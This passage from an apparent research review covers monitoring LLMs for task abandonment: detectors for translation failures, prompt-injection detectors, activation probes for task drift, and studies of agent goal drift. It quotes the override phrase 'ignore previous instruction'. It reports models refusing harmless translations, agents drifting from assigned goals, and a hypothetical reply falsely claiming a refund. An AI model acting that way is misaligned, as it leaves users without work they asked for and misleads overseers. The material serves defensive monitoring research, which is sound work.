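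In the bottom row, the aligner appears to find more than twice as many failures as the QE model. Most of that gap comes from the synthetic prefaces, which make up 47% of all overgenerations. The QE model probably missed so many of them because a good translation follows the preface and keeps the score up. A list of stock phrases would catch many prefaces without either detector.

Excluding the synthetic prefaces and the NMT hallucinations leaves 408 overgenerations that language models produced in ordinary translation. By calculation from the published figures, the QE model caught about 60% of these, the aligner about half, and the two together about 84%. So the aligner isn't clearly the better detector on natural output, and the case for using both is stronger than it looks from the headline figures. On the development examples, only about 13% of the overgenerations set off both detectors.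 On the customer prototype, the two together found all 71 overgenerations.

LaBSE was the best single detector on the German–English NMT data, but Vasileva and Sim found it inadequate in early experiments on minimally detached output, the subtlest kind of failure. LaBSE compares overall meaning, and the additions in this output were too slight and on topic to change it much. For example, adding "breathtaking" to a sentence about a balcony hardly changes what the sentence means.

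### False alarms and helpful additions

The aligner wrongly flagged about 7% of the acceptable translations overall, but the rate varied widely between datasets. Most of the acceptable translations came from the WMT set, where it raised only about seven false alarms in more than 4,800. It wrongly flagged 44% of acceptable output in the development examples and 34% in the minimally detached set. Language doesn't explain the difference, since the WMT set covers Chinese, Japanese and Russian, and the aligner's developers had tuned it further only for English–Italian. Whatever the reason, the rate on ordinary traffic is probably higher than 7%. The QE model's false-positive rate was only about 0.2%.

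The aligner's errors are clearest in the minimally detached set. It caught 17 of the 22 additions, and the five it missed were each a single word long. It also flagged 59 translations that the annotators had not marked as overgenerations. Some of these were plain alignment errors. In an advertisement for a toy train, for example, the "get" in "kids get 56 dinosaur-themed pieces" was translated into Italian as "avranno a disposizione" ("will have at their disposal"), and the aligner failed to link the two.

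Other cases are harder to classify. One translation added "and hoping" after "keeping our fingers crossed". The addition says nothing false, and Vasileva and Sim were unsure whether to label it an overgeneration.

Only three of the 59 were strictly explicitation, which means spelling out something that the source leaves implicit. A language model did this when it expanded "NSW" to "New South Wales" and when it replaced "A&E" with the Italian for "emergency room". An aligner can't distinguish explicitation from invention, because both add words that the source lacks. Explicitation may cause more false alarms with newer models, though only some models are good at it. Language models translated the minimally detached set in 2023, while the clearest examples of explicitation come from 2025 output.

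A monitor that looks only for abandonment can avoid much of this trouble. A refusal produces a long run of unmatched words, so an operator could require a run of ten instead of two, or flag an output only when most of its words are unmatched. Such a rule would ignore "New South Wales" and "breathtaking", but it would also miss short prefaces and short answers.

### How far the RWS results go

The datasets can't show how often language models fail in commercial use, because people collected most of the examples after noticing a problem. Several are very small. The minimally detached set has only 22 additions, so detecting one more would raise recall by almost five percentage points. Outsiders can't check the results on two of the datasets, which contain customer data and remain private, and the QE model is an in-house system. The company has released most of the development examples, the synthetic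 prefaces and the minimally detached set.

Reports on other working systems don't establish how accurate the detectors are. *Failure-Aware Long-Form Translation* (2026) describes a system that retries or uses a fallback when it finds warning signals, such as leftover source text. The paper's evaluation checks whether the signals trigger those actions, but not how accurately they identify real failures.

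### Benchmarks built from language model output

HalloMTBench, the collection of 5,435 confirmed failures from the study of 16 million translations, is much larger than the RWS sets. Wu and colleagues built it partly because leading language models almost never hallucinated on the older datasets. They divide failures into "instruction detachment", where the model leaves the text untranslated or writes in the wrong language, and "source detachment", where it invents content or repeats itself.

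These classes partly overlap with the RWS categories, since both include repetition and invented content. But the RWS categories don't cover faithful translations into the wrong language, and the HalloMTBench classes don't cover refusals. A detector could therefore do well on either collection and still miss a common way of abandoning the task.

The two studies do agree that invented additions are the hardest failures to detect. Wu and colleagues had their panel of three language models rejudge the 5,435 failures and compared the verdicts with the linguists' labels. Agreement was at least 99.86% for repetition, untranslated text and the wrong language, but 93.68% for invented additions.

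Those figures greatly overstate how well the judges detect failures. The linguists saw only translations that these judges had already flagged, so the comparison mainly shows that the panel gives consistent answers. It also includes no acceptable translations, so it can't reveal false alarms. It does usefully show that the judges were less consistent on additions, even among failures they had already found once.

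The prompt for additions has one advantage over word alignment. It asks whether the translation adds specific factual information that the source lacks, so a judge could answer "no" when the translation only expands an acronym. Running the prompt on the RWS false alarms would be a good test, but nobody seems to have done it.

Other recent benchmarks are less useful for this question than you might expect from their dates. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) compared detectors that mark the exact words in an output that the source doesn't support. For translation, the best detector was GPT-5-mini, prompted and with reasoning switched on, with an F1 of 0.435. FAVA, a much smaller fine-tuned model, scored 0.411. But the translations come from a 2021 dataset of NMT output, so these scores don't show how well the detectors work on translations by large language models.

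The HAT dataset may be a better source of future evidence. Chatterjee, Li and colleagues (2026) describe it in *HAT* as the first large-scale resource of its kind. Professional translators marked hallucinated passages in 350,959 samples across 38 language pairs. Each pair has roughly 8,000 to 10,000 samples, so researchers can compare detectors one language pair at a time, which is impossible with a few dozen examples.

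Better training may also make these failures rarer. *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that a separate detector adds cost and delay to every translation, and instead trains the translator to prefer faithful output. This cut hallucination rates by an average of 89% in three target languages not covered by the training. An operator would still need a way to find the remaining failures.

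### Different models fail in different ways

A detector's recall on one language model may not hold for another. *On the Implications of Verbose LLM Outputs* (2024) examined outputs that were refusals or had extra text. Those from Claude 3.5 were mainly refusals, while those from Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large were a more even mix of refusals and commentary. Phi-3-medium and Aya 23 sometimes returned nothing. In HalloMTBench, the most common failure also differed by model, with some mostly producing output in the wrong language and others mostly inventing additions. If an operator replaced a model that tends to refuse with one that tends to add text, the aligner's recall could fall sharply.

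Newer models still differ in this way. In *Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?*, Bansal, Lewis and colleagues (2026) had five language models translate 2,100 pandemic-related sentences between English and each of 36 languages. They prompted the models to give the translation on one line, without explanations. Almost all refusals and blank outputs involved three African languages with little training data: Dinka, Kanuri and Nigerian Fulfulde. The table shows the rates for Dinka and Kanuri.

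| Direction | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Dinka | 45% refusals | 55% blank | 24% refusals |
| English to Kanuri | 37% refusals | 79% blank | 9% refusals |
| Dinka to English | 62% refusals | none reported | 3% refusals, 11% blank |
| Kanuri to English | 35% refusals | none reported | 7% refusals |

These failures are frequent but easy to catch. A check for empty output would find the blanks, and most of the refusals use stock phrases about lacking reliable knowledge of the language. Bansal and colleagues also found loops of repeated syllables in translations into Fulfulde, so repetition is not limited to NMT models and is still worth checking for.

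Fluent failures are a bigger problem. Gemini didn't refuse to translate from Dinka, but four people who rated a sample of 42 of its translations considered only 19% to 33% usable. Some had nothing to do with the source. GPT-5.4 turned a Kanuri sentence about limits on surveillance into a remark that people have ten fingers and ten toes. GPT-4o translated the Fulfulde for "since you have a fever" as "Prepare your mat, we are about to pray." Both outputs are good English, so they would pass a language check.

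External detectors are also at their weakest here. COMET doesn't support any of the three languages, and a word aligner needs an encoder that has learned something about them. A language model used as a judge may be no better at Dinka than the translator was. Most external detectors had the same difficulty with NMT output in HalOmi, and replacing the translator with a language model doesn't remove it. These results come from small or older models, or from GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched off, so the strongest models of late 2026 may do better.

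Even a blank output can be hard to interpret. OpenAI's content filters withheld 27% to 28% of the three GPT models' translations from Lingala into English. Bansal and colleagues could not tell whether the filters had misjudged harmless text or the models had invented something hateful. GPT-5.4-mini also returned blanks in languages with little data when its reasoning was on, because it used so many tokens before it reached the translation. The user gets no translation in any of these cases, but the model has abandoned its task in only some of them. Comparing the source with the output cannot show which ones, so an operator needs the service's record of why the output stopped.

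## Can the same ideas detect abandonment of tasks other than translation?

Many of the ideas apply to other tasks, but most of the detectors need changes. In translation, a monitor has a source text that determines what the output should mean, a large supply of outputs that people have rated, and a simple test of whether the output is in the target language. Other tasks usually lack at least one of these.

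### What translation provides

Translation's biggest advantage is that it has a source text to check the output against. Gumaan (2025) points out in *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* that content with no basis in the input is unwanted in translation and faithful summarisation, whereas creative writing and conversation may allow or even need it. A detector that flags unsupported content would therefore wrongly flag most good stories.

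Ratings are also scarcer for most other tasks, which have nothing like the years of WMT contest data used to train CometKiwi and related models. One of the larger collections is RAGTruth, which *Hallucination Detection using Multi-View Attention Features* (Ogasa and Arase, 2025) uses to test a detector. It has about 18,000 responses from six language models that answered questions, summarised news or turned structured data into text. Annotators marked the hallucinated passages, which occur in about 30% of the answers and summaries and 69% of the data-to-text outputs. They did not label whether a response did a different task from the one assigned.

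| Task | What constrains the output | Rated examples | Cheap test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | The source fixes nearly all of the meaning | Many, covering overall quality | Output language |
| Summarisation | The document limits what the summary can say, but not what it selects | Some, mostly covering invented content | Length, and overlap with the document to detect copying |
| Data extraction | The document fixes the values and the instruction fixes the fields | Usually the operator's own | Whether the output parses, and whether the values occur in the document |
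| Customer support | Policies and account records fix the facts, but many replies are acceptable | Usually the operator's own | Order numbers, required steps |
| Open-ended writing | The prompt sets a subject and perhaps a form | Few, and readers disagree | Length or form, if the user specified one |

Data extraction is probably the easiest of these tasks to monitor, and may be easier than translation. If a model copies an invoice number from a document, a program can search the document for that number without a trained detector. Open-ended writing is probably the hardest to monitor.

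### What could replace the source in a support request

Suppose a customer of a furniture shop writes, "You charged me twice for order 4417. Please refund one payment." The operator has instructed the model to handle billing problems by either starting a refund or passing the case to a person. The model can see the account record, which shows two charges of £89, and the shop's policies, which promise refunds of duplicate charges within five working days.

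No single text here does the work of a translation source, but several texts cover parts of it.

| Stand-in for the source | What a monitor could check with it |
|---|---|
| The customer's message | Whether the reply deals with the duplicate charge |
| The operator's instruction | Whether the reply starts a refund or passes on the case |
| The account record and policies | Whether the amount and the waiting time are right |
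| The log of actions | Whether the refund actually started |

The log matters because the model could write "I have refunded £89" without issuing the refund. That sentence fits the message, the instruction and the policies, so comparing it with them would not reveal that the refund was never made.

### Faithfulness is not the same as doing the task

In the support example, faithfulness (the documents support what the output says) is also distinct from adherence (the output does what the instruction asked). These two properties nearly coincide in translation.

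| | True to the documents | Not true to the documents |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts the task | Confirms a refund of £89 | Confirms a refund of £98 |
| Does something else | Correctly explains the returns policy for damaged furniture | Invents a policy on gift cards |

The explanation of the returns policy is task abandonment, but every sentence in it is accurate, so a detector that only compares the reply with the documents would give it a very good score. The same detector should flag the £98 refund, which is an attempt at the task with a serious error.

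Translation detectors can mostly ignore this distinction, because any output with the right meaning in the right language completes the task. But if a user asks for a summary of an article and the model returns the first three paragraphs word for word, or an accurate French translation, it hasn't written a summary, even though the article supports everything in the output. A monitor for other tasks therefore needs to measure adherence as well as faithfulness, and most existing detectors measure only faithfulness.

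### Attention to the context

Lookback Lens is the closest relative of the attention-based translation detectors. Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, compared how much a model attends to the text it was given with how much it attends to its own output. For each attention head and each output token, they calculated

Lookback ratio = A(context) / (A(context) + A(new))

A(context) is the average attention weight per context token, and A(new) is the average per token the model has already written. Suppose a head puts 0.4 of its attention on a context of 100 tokens and 0.6 on 20 output tokens. The averages are 0.004 and 0.03, so the ratio is 0.004 / (0.004 + 0.03), or about 0.12. If attention were spread evenly over all 120 tokens, the ratio would be 0.5.

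Fu and colleagues found that in decoder-only models, the source's total share of attention shrinks as the output grows. The lookback ratio solves this problem by taking averages, so when attention is spread evenly, the ratio stays at 0.5 however long the output is.

The detector averages each head's ratio over a passage and gives the averages to a logistic regression, a simple classifier that learns one weight for each of Llama-2-7B-Chat's 1,024 heads. Chuang and colleagues trained the classifier on the model's own answers and news summaries, in which GPT-4o had marked the hallucinated passages. In a check on 70 summaries, people agreed with GPT-4o 97% of the time.

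A low ratio doesn't always indicate a hallucination. For some heads, the classifier learned that more attention to the model's own output was a sign of accurate output, perhaps because those heads keep the text consistent. Using only the heads where attention to the context was the good sign gave worse results, so one overall measure of attention to the context would lose useful information.

To test transfer between tasks, the researchers trained the classifier on answers and tested it on summaries, then did the reverse. They compared it with a classifier that uses the model's hidden states (its internal vectors) and with a ready-made entailment model of the same kind as XNLI. The table shows AUC. In the "marked" columns, the detector received passages with boundaries taken from the annotation. In the "windows" columns, it scored successive eight-token chunks.

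| Detector | Summaries, marked | Summaries, windows | Answers, marked | Answers, windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookback Lens, trained on the other task | 85.3% | 66.1% | 82.0% | 66.0% |
| Hidden states (layer 28), trained on the other task | 83.6% | 57.7% | 84.7% | 58.8% |
| Entailment model | 76.6% | 57.1% | 58.6% | 61.8% |

Scoring windows of text is closer to live use than scoring marked passages, because nobody marks passages in live traffic. With windows, Lookback Lens scored 85% to 87% on the task it was trained on, about 20 percentage points higher than on a new task. Abandonment might be easier to detect in this respect, because a monitor can score the response as a single passage if the whole response is the failure. However, Chuang and colleagues tested only invented details.

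They also moved the detector from the 7B model to Llama-2-13B-Chat, which has 1,600 heads. No head in one model corresponds directly to a head in the other, so they ran both models on the same text and fitted a linear regression that predicts the 7B model's ratios from the 13B model's. This let them use the classifier without retraining it.

| Training task and test task | Detector trained on the 13B model | Detector moved from the 7B model |
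|---|---|---|
| Answers, then summaries | 84.0% | 73.5% |
| Summaries, then answers | 84.3% | 78.2% |
| Answers, then other answers | 93.3% | 80.6% |

These figures are for marked passages. The detector still works when moved to the other model, but it loses 6 to 13 percentage points, and the two models belong to the same family. An operator who replaces a model would probably do better to label about 1,000 new examples, roughly as many as the original training required.

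Ogasa and Arase use attention differently. Their three features describe how the output's tokens attend to one another:

- Average incoming attention measures how much later tokens draw on a token.
- Incoming attention entropy measures how evenly those later tokens draw on it.
- Outgoing attention entropy measures how widely the token itself draws on earlier ones.

The last of these is

γᵢ = −(1/log i) × Σⱼ αᵢⱼ log αᵢⱼ

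where αᵢⱼ is the attention from token i to token j. Dividing by log i puts every token on a scale from 0 to 1. If the fourth token spreads its attention equally over four positions, the value is 1. If it puts 0.97 on one position and 0.01 on each of the others, the value is 0.12. This is close to the attention entropy that did poorly in Fomicheva and colleagues' translation tests, but here a small trained network receives a separate value for every head instead of one average.

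The attention can come from a different model than the one that wrote the text. RAGTruth includes output from GPT-4, whose internals are not public, so Ogasa and Arase had Llama-3-8B read each prompt and response and used its attention. An operator with access only to text could do the same. The table gives three detectors' F1 scores, out of 100, for finding the hallucinated tokens.

| Detector | Answers | Data-to-text | Summaries |
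|---|---|---|---|
| Three attention features | 56.3 | 55.3 | 42.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned to list hallucinated passages | 59.7 | 50.4 | 41.6 |
| Lookback Lens, eight-token windows | 20.5 | 0.6 | 0.0 |

Lookback Lens did so badly because it labelled almost every token as faithful, which is usually correct when hallucinated tokens are rare. F1, unlike AUC, depends on the threshold, so the detector may still have ranked the tokens better than chance. It also had to use attention from a substitute model, which Chuang and colleagues never intended.

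The three features measure attention within the output, not attention to the document or the instruction, so a fluent, consistent response to the wrong task could look normal.

### Attention to the instruction

Attention Tracker measures something closer to adherence. Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Tracker*, studied prompt injection and found that successful attacks draw some heads' attention away from the original instruction and towards the planted one. The detector looks at the last token of the prompt, just before the model starts to write, and calculates a focus score:

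Focus score = average, over the chosen heads, of the total attention to the instruction

A low score suggests an attack. The choice of heads is important because most heads don't react. The researchers generated 30 ordinary sentences, made a second copy of each with a simple "ignore previous instruction" attack at the end, and kept a head only if

(μ_normal − 4σ_normal) − (μ_attack + 4σ_attack) > 0

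where μ is the head's mean attention to the instruction and σ is the standard deviation. Suppose a head's attention to the instruction averages 0.60 on normal prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.02, and 0.20 on attacks, with a standard deviation of 0.03. The result is 0.52 − 0.32 = 0.20, so the head stays. If the standard deviation on attacks were 0.09, the result would be −0.04 and the head would go.

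Only 0.3% of Llama-3-8B's heads passed. Using only these heads gave an AUC of 98.6% on one dataset, compared with 82.1% using all heads. This may help explain why the instruction's contribution looked small when Zaranis and colleagues measured it across a whole model. Across five small models and two datasets of short prompts, the AUC was between 97% and 100%.

These results do not generalize well to agents, which are models that carry out tasks by calling tools and reading the output. Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, tested the same five models on four datasets, including AgentDojo, where the attacks are hidden in material the agent retrieves, such as bank records. They also built a replacement, AttnDA, that learns a weight for every head instead of selecting a few and treating them equally. The table gives the average AUC.

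| Dataset | Attention Tracker, original method | Attention Tracker, heads chosen on this dataset | AttnDA, trained on this dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| deepset (short prompts) | 97% | 98% | 92% |
| LLMail-Inject (emails) | 89% | 93% | 89% |
| InjecAgent (tool results) | 72% | 95% | 94% |
| AgentDojo (tool results) | 57% | 62% | 94% |

On AgentDojo, the original method is only slightly better than guessing. The inputs are much longer, and the focus scores of normal and attacked inputs largely overlap. In Qwen2-1.5B, about 42% of heads attended to the instruction more during an attack, the opposite of what Attention Tracker assumes. AttnDA can also use those heads. But when Kawasaki and Lee trained it on any of the other datasets, its AUC on AgentDojo was 62% to 65%, so most of the improvement depends on examples from the same setting. The AgentDojo figures come from only 51 samples.

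Attention Tracker's main limit for detecting general abandonment is that it is designed to detect competition from a planted instruction. A model can refuse a harmless request or start commenting on a document without such an instruction in its prompt. The focus score might still fall in those cases, but these tests include only attacks.

### Activations before and after reading

Activations may show more directly than attention which task a model is about to do. Wu and colleagues' translation features are one example, but finding them required a search specific to translation. *Get my drift?* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2024) presents a more general method. It defines "task drift" as any departure from the user's instructions caused by external text that the model reads, such as an email or a web page.

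The method first gives the model only the user's task and records the activations at the last token of the prompt. It then gives the model the task together with the external text and records the activations again. In both cases, the prompt ends by asking the model to list the requests it is going to carry out, although the model never has to write the list. The difference between the two recordings is the activation delta:

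Δ = h(task and text) − h(task)

P(drift) = σ(w · Δ + b)

Here h is the activation vector at one layer, w and b are learned weights, and σ converts the result into a probability. The second line is a linear probe, which is another logistic regression. Suppose the activation vector has two numbers instead of thousands, the vector for the task is (0.2, 0.5), w is (1, 4) and b is −2. If ordinary text changes the vector to (0.3, 0.6), the delta is (0.1, 0.1) and the probability is 0.18. If text with a planted instruction changes it to (0.3, 1.5), the delta is (0.1, 1.0) and the probability is 0.89.

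Subtracting the first recording means that the probe doesn't have to be trained on every possible task. It only has to detect whether the text has changed what the model is about to do. Abdelnabi and colleagues trained the probe on Wikipedia paragraphs with harmless planted tasks, such as trivia questions. They tested it on kinds of planted task absent from training, including programming requests, malicious instructions and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training.

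| Test | AUC |
|---|---|
| Unseen kinds of planted task, best layer in each of six models | 99.4% to 99.9% |
| User asks for one language, planted text asks for another | 99.9% |
| User's and planted questions are about the same paragraph | 99.9% |
| Planted question compared with the same question as a natural part of the text | 99.7% |
| Harder private set, without retraining | 93.4% |
| Harder private set, after retraining | 98.9% |

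The language test resembles a case from *Last Translation Benchmark* in which a sentence in the source text says that the target language should be different. The test's results suggest that a probe can detect a planted change of language before the model writes anything. However, the paper that reports the test prints identical figures for it and the same-paragraph test at all five layers, so one set may be a copying error.

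The natural-question test shows that the choice of layer matters. The ordinary text contained a sentence such as "you may be wondering: what's the capital of France?", followed by the answer, while the planted version contained an instruction for the model to answer. The AUC was 57.7% at layer 7 of a small Phi-3 model and 99.7% at layer 23.

The harder set had about 13,000 examples, including very long documents, code and several languages. Without retraining, the probe did much better than Prompt Guard, an open, text-only classifier from Meta that scored 72.8%. A proprietary classifier scored 95.9%, but its developers had trained it on similar data.

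The method's main limit for monitoring abandonment is that it gives similar scores whether or not the model obeys the planted instruction. Abdelnabi and colleagues see this as an advantage for security, since any instruction in external text is a warning sign. But it causes false alarms for an operator who wants to know whether the model did its job. If a translation service receives a customer's letter full of requests, a correct translation and a reply that follows the requests could both set off the alarm.

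A test with real ChatGPT conversations shows how this could happen. The researchers asked Mixtral 8x7B to summarise the conversations, which contain many instructions, and used a version of the detector that measures the distance between the two recordings. The average distance was 0.55 for ordinary text, 1.57 for planted instructions and 1.15 for the harmless conversations, which is more than halfway from ordinary text to an attack. A strongly worded prompt telling the model to ignore instructions in the conversation reduced the average for the harmless conversations to 0.54. Careful prompts may remove many false alarms, and the drop suggests that the activations reflect what the model treats as an instruction, not just the presence of one.

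The near-perfect results may also depend on the training data. Kawasaki and Lee trained a simpler activation classifier, without the "before" recording, on each of their four datasets. It usually did well on new examples from the same dataset, but its AUC averaged 58% on the other datasets. Their training sets were much smaller than those of Abdelnabi and colleagues, who used at least 40,000 examples. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) also suggests that training on realistic data helps. Its probes, which look for misuse rather than abandonment, detected harm in deployment data better when the training set included such data.

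Linear probes may also work less well when models reason at length. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) trained probes to predict from a model's activations, before it writes anything, whether it will succeed. When GPT-OSS-20B reasoned at length, a linear probe had an AUC of 64% on one measure, compared with 76% for a small nonlinear network. The activations still held some information about success that the linear probe could no longer extract. Many current models reason before they answer, so a linear probe that worked on the models of 2024 needs to be tested again on these.

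### Entailment checks

Operators who see only text can start with entailment. For translation, Dale and colleagues checked it in both directions.

Entailment checks have to be set up differently for other tasks. A summary is supposed to leave things out, so the only useful check is whether the document entails the summary. For a support reply, the premise would have to combine the account record and the policies, and some sentences can't be checked because they are neither true nor false. "Could you confirm your address?" doesn't follow from any document, but it may be the right question to ask the customer.

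Researchers have already used entailment on several tasks at once. *SemEval-2024 Shared Task 6* (2024), also called SHROOM, was a competition to detect hallucinations in translation, paraphrasing and writing dictionary-style definitions. Some entrants used entailment models, and at least one combined them with cosine similarity. According to *AILS-NTUA at SemEval-2024 Task 6* (2024), five annotators labelled each output, and the majority vote determined whether it counted as a hallucination. The organisers also measured how well each system predicted the share of annotators who saw a hallucination, which is useful for borderline cases.

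*Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (Gogoulou, Zahra and colleagues, 2025) compares an entailment model with language models. Each example has a source sentence, a good output and a bad output that adds to or contradicts the source, and the detector has to pick the bad one. Most of the bad outputs contain deliberate errors, such as a changed number, name or tense. The test set has 119 examples for each paraphrasing language and 100 for each translation direction. The table shows F1 out of 100. The Mixtral scores are averages over six English prompts.

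| Task | Entailment model | Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| English paraphrase | 90 | 81 |
| Swedish paraphrase | 92 | 83 |
| English to French | 82 | 82 |
| French to English | 88 | 80 |
| English to German | 73 | 79 |
| German to English | 78 | 82 |

The much smaller entailment model did better than the language models on the paraphrasing task, where both sentences are in the same language. Either Mixtral or Llama-3-70B-Instruct beat it in every translation direction except French to English. Gogoulou and colleagues suggest that language models have an advantage in translation because they saw many translations in training. If so, an operator who monitors tasks in a single language may not need a large judge for this part of the monitoring.

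Some judges also abandoned their own task. The smallest, with 1.7 billion parameters, sometimes translated or paraphrased the source sentence instead of judging the two outputs. With some prompts, a 20-billion-parameter Swedish model produced a reply that it was hard to say without more context for almost every example. A monitor should therefore check that a judge's reply is a valid verdict before using it.

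The test is easier than live monitoring because a detector that compares two outputs doesn't need a threshold, but harder because a changed date is much subtler than a response to the wrong task. The models are also old, and newer judges would probably do better. But the test measures only faithfulness, and an accurate answer to the wrong question could pass an entailment check, however good the check is.

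### Using a translation quality model unchanged

No published study appears to have used an unmodified translation QE model to detect abandonment of other tasks, and the developers of these models don't suggest doing so. For example, *WMT24 QE task2 baseline* scores a translation and labels its words as good or bad, and its model card lists the intended use as evaluating translations without a reference translation.

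QE models will probably fail on most other tasks, because they give high scores to outputs that mean the same thing as the source. If an operator gave a QE model a customer's complaint as the source and the reply as the output, even a perfect reply would score badly, because "I have refunded £89" doesn't mean "You charged me twice". A reply that repeated the complaint would get the best score. Paraphrasing is the most promising exception, since a paraphrase should also keep the meaning of its source.

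The training method should transfer to other tasks better than the trained model. An operator could collect requests and replies, have people rate how well each reply does the task, and train an encoder to predict the ratings. The collection should include plenty of very bad replies, as Guerreiro and colleagues' comparison of CometKiwi with COMET-QE suggests.

### Off-topic classifiers and format checks

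Some text-only methods measure adherence more directly, and the simplest is off-topic detection. *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* (2024) defines an off-topic prompt as one outside the scope set by the system prompt, the operator's standing instruction to the model. A language model writes many system prompts, each with on-topic and off-topic user prompts, and a classifier learns to tell the on-topic prompts from the off-topic ones. This requires no real traffic, so an operator can train the classifier before launch.

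That classifier checks only the user's request. An operator could train a second classifier to check the model's replies in the same way, by generating system prompts with good and bad replies. It would catch a furniture shop's assistant that started writing poetry. It would probably not flag the explanation of the returns policy, because returns are within the shop's scope. To catch that reply, the classifier would also need the customer's message and training examples of replies that deal with the wrong problem.

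Format checks are the nearest equivalent of language identification. If an extraction task requires a JSON object with an invoice number, a date and a total, a program can test whether the output parses and contains all three fields. A refusal or a conversational summary of the invoice fails this test. The program can then check that the date is valid and that the invoice number occurs in the document.

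Like a language check, a format check can pass an output when the model hasn't done the task. A model could return a valid object with "unknown" in every field, or copy the number of a different invoice mentioned in the text. A strict check can also reject a correct output, for example when the model puts an introductory sentence before the object. Operators should record that as a formatting error rather than as abandonment, just as they should distinguish a translation with a preface from a refusal.

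Support replies and stories have fewer fixed features, but an operator can sometimes create one. If the instruction requires every support reply to end with a case number and one of four outcome codes, a missing code is easy to detect. The code doesn't show that the outcome is right, and a model can add it to an irrelevant reply, so checking for the code works best alongside the log of actions.

### Judges that receive the instruction

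An LLM judge can check adherence for almost any task if its prompt includes the instruction. For the support request, the judge would receive the operator's instruction, the customer's message, the relevant records and the reply. It could then assess separately whether the reply attempts what the customer and operator asked for and whether the records support the reply's claims. A single overall score would hide the difference between the £98 refund and the accurate explanation of the wrong policy.

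The HAD classifier addresses something close to the first question, but its definition of the wrong type of task might not cover the explanation of the returns policy, since that is still a support reply.

*Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) tested a similar judge on agents. Its monitor receives the agent's role and goal, and the evidence so far. With GPT-4o or the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B as the judge, the monitor had an F1 above 93 for drift on every benchmark and left at least 95.8% of normal runs unflagged. Gemma-4-E4B-it, a smaller judge, was worse at detecting subtle drift.

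The same monitor had more trouble with agents that kept rechecking evidence instead of answering, because careful work can look the same. Its performance depended more on whether the environment showed that the task was complete than on the judge's ability. A support system can record that a refund has gone through, and an extraction system that every field is filled, but a request to think about a question or write a story produces no such record. Changing the threshold or the judge can't supply that missing evidence.

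## Can a monitor notice drift that builds up over a long conversation or agent run?

A monitor can detect some gradual drift, but only if it compares each step with the original task and tracks small changes over time. Detectors that score one response at a time can miss it, because a model can leave its task through a series of steps that each follow sensibly from the last.

### Why each step can look reasonable

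Suppose the furniture shop's customer asks about the duplicate charge, and the model replies that it is looking at the sofa order. The customer mentions a stain on the sofa, the model recommends a cleaner, and ten messages later they are discussing carpets. Every reply fits the message before it, but the model never refunds the duplicate charge.

*Beyond Suspicious Steps* examines agent runs in which every step used ordinary tools but the run as a whole drifted away from the user's task. Nine measures of single steps, including token uncertainty and consistency, had AUCs of at most 73%. On the same runs, a language model that scored departures from the agent's role, goal and evidence had AUCs of 97% to 99%. However, the model scored finished runs, which is easier than catching drift as it happens.

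A model can change direction without drifting. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) describes an agent fixing an authentication bug. If it updates a related security library, it is still fixing the bug, but if it starts to optimise unrelated database queries, it has drifted. The user can also change the task. If the customer had asked about carpets after getting the refund, the model would have been right to answer.

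### Evidence that models drift

*Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test in which two copies of a chatbot, each with its own system prompt, talked to each other for eight rounds. The researchers then went back to each round and replaced the partner's message with a question that tested whether the chatbot still followed its system prompt. For an instruction to reply in French, for example, the score was a language identifier's confidence that the reply was in French. Over the eight rounds, Llama-2-70B followed its own system prompt less and its partner's more. In one attention head of a smaller Llama-2 model, the system prompt's share of attention was steady within each reply but dropped sharply from one turn to the next. These drops could help explain the drift, but the two might just occur together.

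Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured drift in agents that act. Their agents managed a simulated investment fund with a goal such as maximising profit, while news and emails pushed them towards a conflicting goal, such as cutting emissions. The score compares each test run with a run without that pressure:

Goal drift = max(0, φ_baseline − φ_test)

Here φ is the share of the available budget that the agent invested in stocks suited to its assigned goal. If it invested 80% in the baseline run and 60% in the test run, the score is 0.2. Four models from 2024 scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when a simple prompt told them to maximise profit. A more forceful prompt reduced the drift considerably.

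In a harder test, the agents were told to pursue profit temporarily and then return to cutting emissions. Most drifted more when the temporary phase was longer, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs. Agents were also worse at selling their old, unsuitable stocks than at buying suitable new ones. A monitor that checks only the actions an agent takes would miss this kind of drift, in which the agent fails to act.

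Distance from the original instruction doesn't seem to be the main cause of drift. Most of the drift disappeared when Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with one meaningless message of the same length. When they instead filled it with meaningless replies from the agent, drift increased with the number of replies. This suggests that agents copy patterns from their own earlier output, though most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

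*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the investment test with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under the original pressure, all the newer models showed almost no drift over 30 steps. But when they took over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted, several continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the settings. An operator who passes work from a weaker model to a stronger one therefore can't assume the stronger one will correct any earlier drift.

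*When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (Zhu and Yuan, 2026) tested whether seven models kept following standing instructions, such as replying in exactly three bullet points, during a conversation. A response passed if it followed the instruction and answered the current question. Most models were steady, and the average pass rate was 90.9% at turn 3 and 90.0% at turn 12. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the exception, averaging 62.4% and falling by ten percentage points.

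*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) found a steeper decline in 1,400 simulated conversations of 50 turns each. With a single rule to follow, accuracy fell by an average of 26% between the first and last turns. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, lost up to 12%, but 40% when the user added more rules. When the user replaced the old rule with a new one, accuracy returned to about its starting level and then fell again. A reminder of the task might therefore help, although the test replaced rules instead of repeating them.

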